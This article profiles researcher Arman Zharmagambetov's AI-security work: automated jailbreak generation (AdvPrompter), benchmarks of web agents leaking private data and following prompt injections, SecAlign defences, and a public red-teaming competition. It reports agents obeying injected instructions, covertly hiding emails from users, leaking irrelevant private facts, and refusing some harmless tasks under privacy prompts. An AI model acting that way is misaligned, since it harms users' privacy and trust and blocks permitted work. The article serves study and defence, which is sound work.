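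Tian's wider programme was to use learned models to guide optimization. He has since left Meta. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that he had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that aims to build AI that can improve itself.

Brandon Amos, the second author of LANCER, had written his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on building optimization problems into neural networks. In 2023 he published a tutorial on amortized optimization. His CV, last updated in October 2025, lists him at Meta from 2019 to 2025 and lists no later employer (Amos, 2025). He and Zharmagambetov also wrote AlgoTune, a 2025 test of whether language models can speed up numerical programs, with 22 others, according to ML Anthology's publication list.

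Anselm Paulus, another future collaborator, was a co-author of DBB, a 2020 method for approximating gradients through a solver. DBB did worse than LANCER on the grid and knapsack tasks. Paulus and Zharmagambetov were later joint first authors on AdvPrompter, a method for attacking language models.

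## How did he come to work on AI security, and what has he said about it?

Zharmagambetov came to AI security through optimization. In April 2024 he and Anselm Paulus of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems released AdvPrompter, a method for red-teaming language models. In his CV, he lists it under "ML-guided optimization", together with LANCER. Most of his later work is about whether AI agents protect private data, whether attackers can take control of them, and how to train models to resist such attacks.

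### AdvPrompter

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak can still get them to answer. To find jailbreaks before others do, developers can pay people to look for them, which is slow, or use a program. Earlier programs had to search for a new wording for every request, which is a discrete optimization problem.

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a second language model to write the test inputs. They alternated between searching for better inputs and training the model to produce similar ones, a method they call alternating optimization. They compare the approach to LANCER because both are forms of amortized optimization.

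The trained model writes an input in one or two seconds, about 800 times faster than earlier methods, not counting the 16 or more hours of training. The success rate was close to 100% against some open models of the time but below 50% against Meta's Llama 2. The main results relied on a simple keyword check that sometimes counted harmless answers as successes. A stricter judge lowered the rates by 10–15%.

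Paulus and colleagues also used AdvPrompter for defence. They trained models to refuse the inputs it generated, and the models became more resistant while keeping their general knowledge. But the test used AdvPrompter's own attacks, so it is weak evidence that the models would resist other kinds of attack.

The code is public, and an attacker can use it as easily as a developer can. Paulus and colleagues defend such work by arguing that jailbreaks are already widespread and easy to reproduce, so developers have to find and fix the weaknesses first. They add that testing by hand has blind spots and can give "a false sense of security". These are good reasons for developers to have fast attack tools, but weaker reasons to give them to everyone, since slow search methods hold attackers back too.

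The paper appeared at ICML in 2025. By then the models attacked in the paper were old, but automated attackers had become a normal part of testing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of them, Shade, from the security company Gray Swan, is used in evaluations of the most advanced models.

### Chuan Guo

Tian and Amos also co-wrote AdvPrompter, but the security specialist among its five authors was Chuan Guo. Guo describes his field on his homepage as the security and privacy of machine learning, and he had published a method for attacking language models in 2021. He later co-authored all of Zharmagambetov's main papers on agents and defences, so he probably played a large part in Zharmagambetov's move into security. Zharmagambetov has not described how that move happened.

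Guo now appears to work at OpenAI. His homepage still lists Meta, but a Chuan Guo is the first author of a March 2026 paper from OpenAI. He is very likely the same person, because Sicheng Zhu is also a lead author of that paper, and the bibliography dblp lists a 2024 paper on jailbreaks that Guo wrote with Zhu, Amos, Tian and Evtimov.

He is still working on the same problem. A model receives instructions from its developer, its user and the web pages it reads. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to follow the most trusted source when instructions conflict. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini this way against attacks generated during training, and its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

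### Do agents keep private information private?

An agent can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. In one test, an agent was asked to approve a change on GitLab, a site where programmers review each other's code, and was given a chat in which colleagues discussed the change. The chat also mentioned that one of them, Rachel, would soon be away. The agent needed the chat to do its job, but it also mentioned Rachel's absence in its comment on the site, which it had no reason to do.

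In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Their standard was data minimization, meaning an agent should use sensitive information only if the task requires it. Zharmagambetov is the first of six authors.

The benchmark has 246 tasks on working copies of GitLab, Reddit and an online shop. For each task, people wrote an instruction and a story outline that included private facts irrelevant to the task, such as an illness, a loan or a religion. A language model turned the outline into a realistic chat, email or note. A program checked whether the agent had completed the task, and GPT-4o checked whether each of the agent's actions had revealed any of the private facts.

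| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak | Completed, with privacy instructions | Leaks, with privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 36.2% | 41.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.1% | 45.9% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0% | 25.2% | 42.3% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | 11.8% | 38.6% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 9.8% | 30.9% | 6.5% |

The privacy instructions explained what counts as sensitive and gave worked examples. With them, the agents leaked far less but completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because they refused some harmless ones. Having another model filter the data beforehand or check the output afterwards worked less well.

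Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write a long text. Of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, 89 led to a leak by at least one agent. Adding a product to a wish list led to a leak in only one of 26 tasks.

Earlier researchers had mostly asked models whether sharing a piece of information would be appropriate. Zharmagambetov and colleagues argue that this makes models look more careful than they are. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the table comparing models' answers with their behavior as agents seems to contain an error. Its privacy scores for agents are identical to their task completion rates. The privacy scores from the main results support the argument for only some models. GPT-4o gave the careful answer in 91.5% of cases but avoided leaks in only 63.8% when carrying out tasks, and GPT-4o mini had a similar gap. For GPT-4 Turbo the two figures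 were almost the same. Both Llama models scored higher on privacy when carrying out tasks than when answering questions.

The benchmark covers only three websites and fictional people, and the agents failed more than half of the tasks. Failure rates do not explain the differences in leaks, since GPT-4o mini completed about as many tasks as Claude but leaked more than four times as often.

### Can a stranger take over an agent?

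In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works against agents that use the web. Zharmagambetov and Ivan Evtimov, a colleague at FAIR, are joint first authors, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS that year.

Evtimov and colleagues considered earlier tests unrealistic. Some gave the attacker control of a whole website, but someone who controls a shop's checkout page can steal card numbers without any help from an agent. Others counted an attack as successful if the agent merely printed a certain phrase. In WASP, the attacker is an ordinary user on copies of GitLab and Reddit who can write posts and comments but cannot change the sites. WASP includes 21 attacker goals that would do real damage, such as deleting the victim's project or changing the email address of an account.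 They wrote the injected instructions by hand and ran everything in a closed environment so that no real users were at risk.

They measured how often the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions, which ranged from 16% to 86% depending on the agent, and how often the attacker's goal was achieved, which ranged from 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, had the highest rate on both. Agents often started on the attacker's task and then failed to finish it, just as they failed at many ordinary tasks. In the final version of the paper, Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". They warned that more capable agents could be more dangerous unless developers also improved their defences.

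Results for newer models suggest that developers did. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) also ran WASP on several commercial models in *Meta-SecAlign*, which they revised in September 2026. GPT-5 completed 59.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 32.4% for GPT-4o, and never started to follow the injected instructions. Gemini 3 Pro started to follow them in 1.2% of cases, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44.1%.

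But WASP's injections are public and don't change, so a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to others. On another benchmark, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections diverted GPT-5 in 13% of tasks. The average for six models was 25%.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Zharmagambetov's work on defence began with *SecAlign* (2024), whose first author is Sizhe Chen, a doctoral student at Berkeley. SecAlign keeps the user's instructions and outside material in separate, labelled parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions.

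Suppose a user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a document. The document says "omelette", followed by a question about the history of yoga. The model should give the recipe and ignore the question. Training uses thousands of such cases, each with a preferred answer (the recipe) and a rejected one (the history of yoga), and minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

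Here x is the input with the injected question, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer with probability π, and the original model gives it with probability π₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training makes the recipe twice as likely and the history of yoga half as likely. If β is 1, the loss falls to about 0.22. This method, direct preference optimization, is a standard way to train language models on people's preferences.

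The first SecAlign paper reported that its method made models much safer while keeping them useful. But when Chen and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the model became much worse as an agent. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as email and banking, the share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

They found two causes. First, SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last. In an agent's input, that is often the user's real request, so the model frequently produced nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning instead. Second, the training answers came from an outdated OpenAI model, and imitating them made the newer model worse. Meta-SecAlign uses the model's own answers from before the training. Both changes were needed. The model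 completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks with both, but only 15.5% with either one alone.

| Test of Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP: tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP: attacker's goal achieved | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Attacks tailored to the model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

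SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo means little because the model does almost nothing, which makes it hard to misuse. Meta-SecAlign's large gain in completed tasks is unusual. Three other models completed slightly fewer tasks after the same training, and Chen and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.3 improved.

The defended model could still process commands as text. When asked to rephrase a command found in a document, it did so correctly in 78.9% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which tended to obey the command instead.

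The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that an attacker who can study the model and search for words that work against it still succeeds almost half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection "is not solved". The defence also does nothing against a malicious user, and it relies on the agent to label correctly which text is trusted.

Zharmagambetov is the second of four authors, and the paper credits Chen and Guo with equal technical contributions. Chen says on his homepage that he works with Zharmagambetov under a joint Meta-Berkeley programme, so Zharmagambetov may have acted partly as a mentor.

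He has also worked on attacks. In 2025 he co-authored a paper on automated testing of defences against prompt injection. In 2026 he was the last author, with Chen as first, of a paper on injections hidden in images. These injections succeeded against a model with the Meta-SecAlign defence.

### A public competition

People can often find attacks that a fixed test misses. In late 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 AI models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, for prizes totalling $40,000. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Zharmagambetov is one of the paper's 31 authors. Eleven of the authors are from Meta, and the lead contributors are all from Gray Swan.

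In 41 scenarios, an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary. The user would see a normal summary and have no reason to check.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SecAlign-70B had scored well on fixed tests but was easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models.

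Even a 0.5% rate is not very reassuring, because attackers can keep trying. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The attacks that worked on it also worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

The rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information a real attacker usually would not have. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

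Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist is not enough. They recommend building agents so that outside text cannot determine what the agents do, and limiting the actions available to them.

They were more cautious about publishing attacks than Paulus and colleagues had been in 2024. They released the test environment but only 95 of the successful attacks, all against the open model Qwen, and none of these worked on any closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and government institutes in Britain and the United States received everything. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

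### His public statements

Zharmagambetov's best-documented public talk on safety was a June 2024 lecture at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan, titled "Guardrailing AI Systems for Safety and Robustness: A Discrete Optimization Perspective". More than 90 people attended, in person or online. According to *A thought-provoking generative AI lecture was delivered by Dr. Arman Zharmagambetov* (2024), a report by the host institute, ISSAI, he argued that discrete optimization has a crucial role in making AI systems safe.

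He illustrated this with two of his own projects, GenCO and AdvPrompter. Only GenCO can guarantee that its results satisfy the rules. AdvPrompter searches for jailbreaks, and a failed search does not prove that none exist.

His other recorded views are about research priorities and appear mostly in co-authored papers. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov and colleagues call for agents that responsibly handle the information entrusted to them. In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues urge researchers to demonstrate stronger attacks under realistic conditions. They also criticize AI companies for keeping many of their security tests private, which prevents outsiders from reproducing the results or comparing models.

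He has also given podcast interviews about generative AI and optimization (Nfactorial, October 2023) and about the development of AI and of language models in Kazakhstan (Narikbi, March 2023 and June 2024).

He has made no known statement on catastrophic risk from AI, on regulation, or on whether companies should make their most powerful models public. Chen and colleagues released the Meta-SecAlign models and code so that researchers could improve attacks and defences together. That was a decision by four authors about one defence, so it does not show what Zharmagambetov thinks about open models in general.
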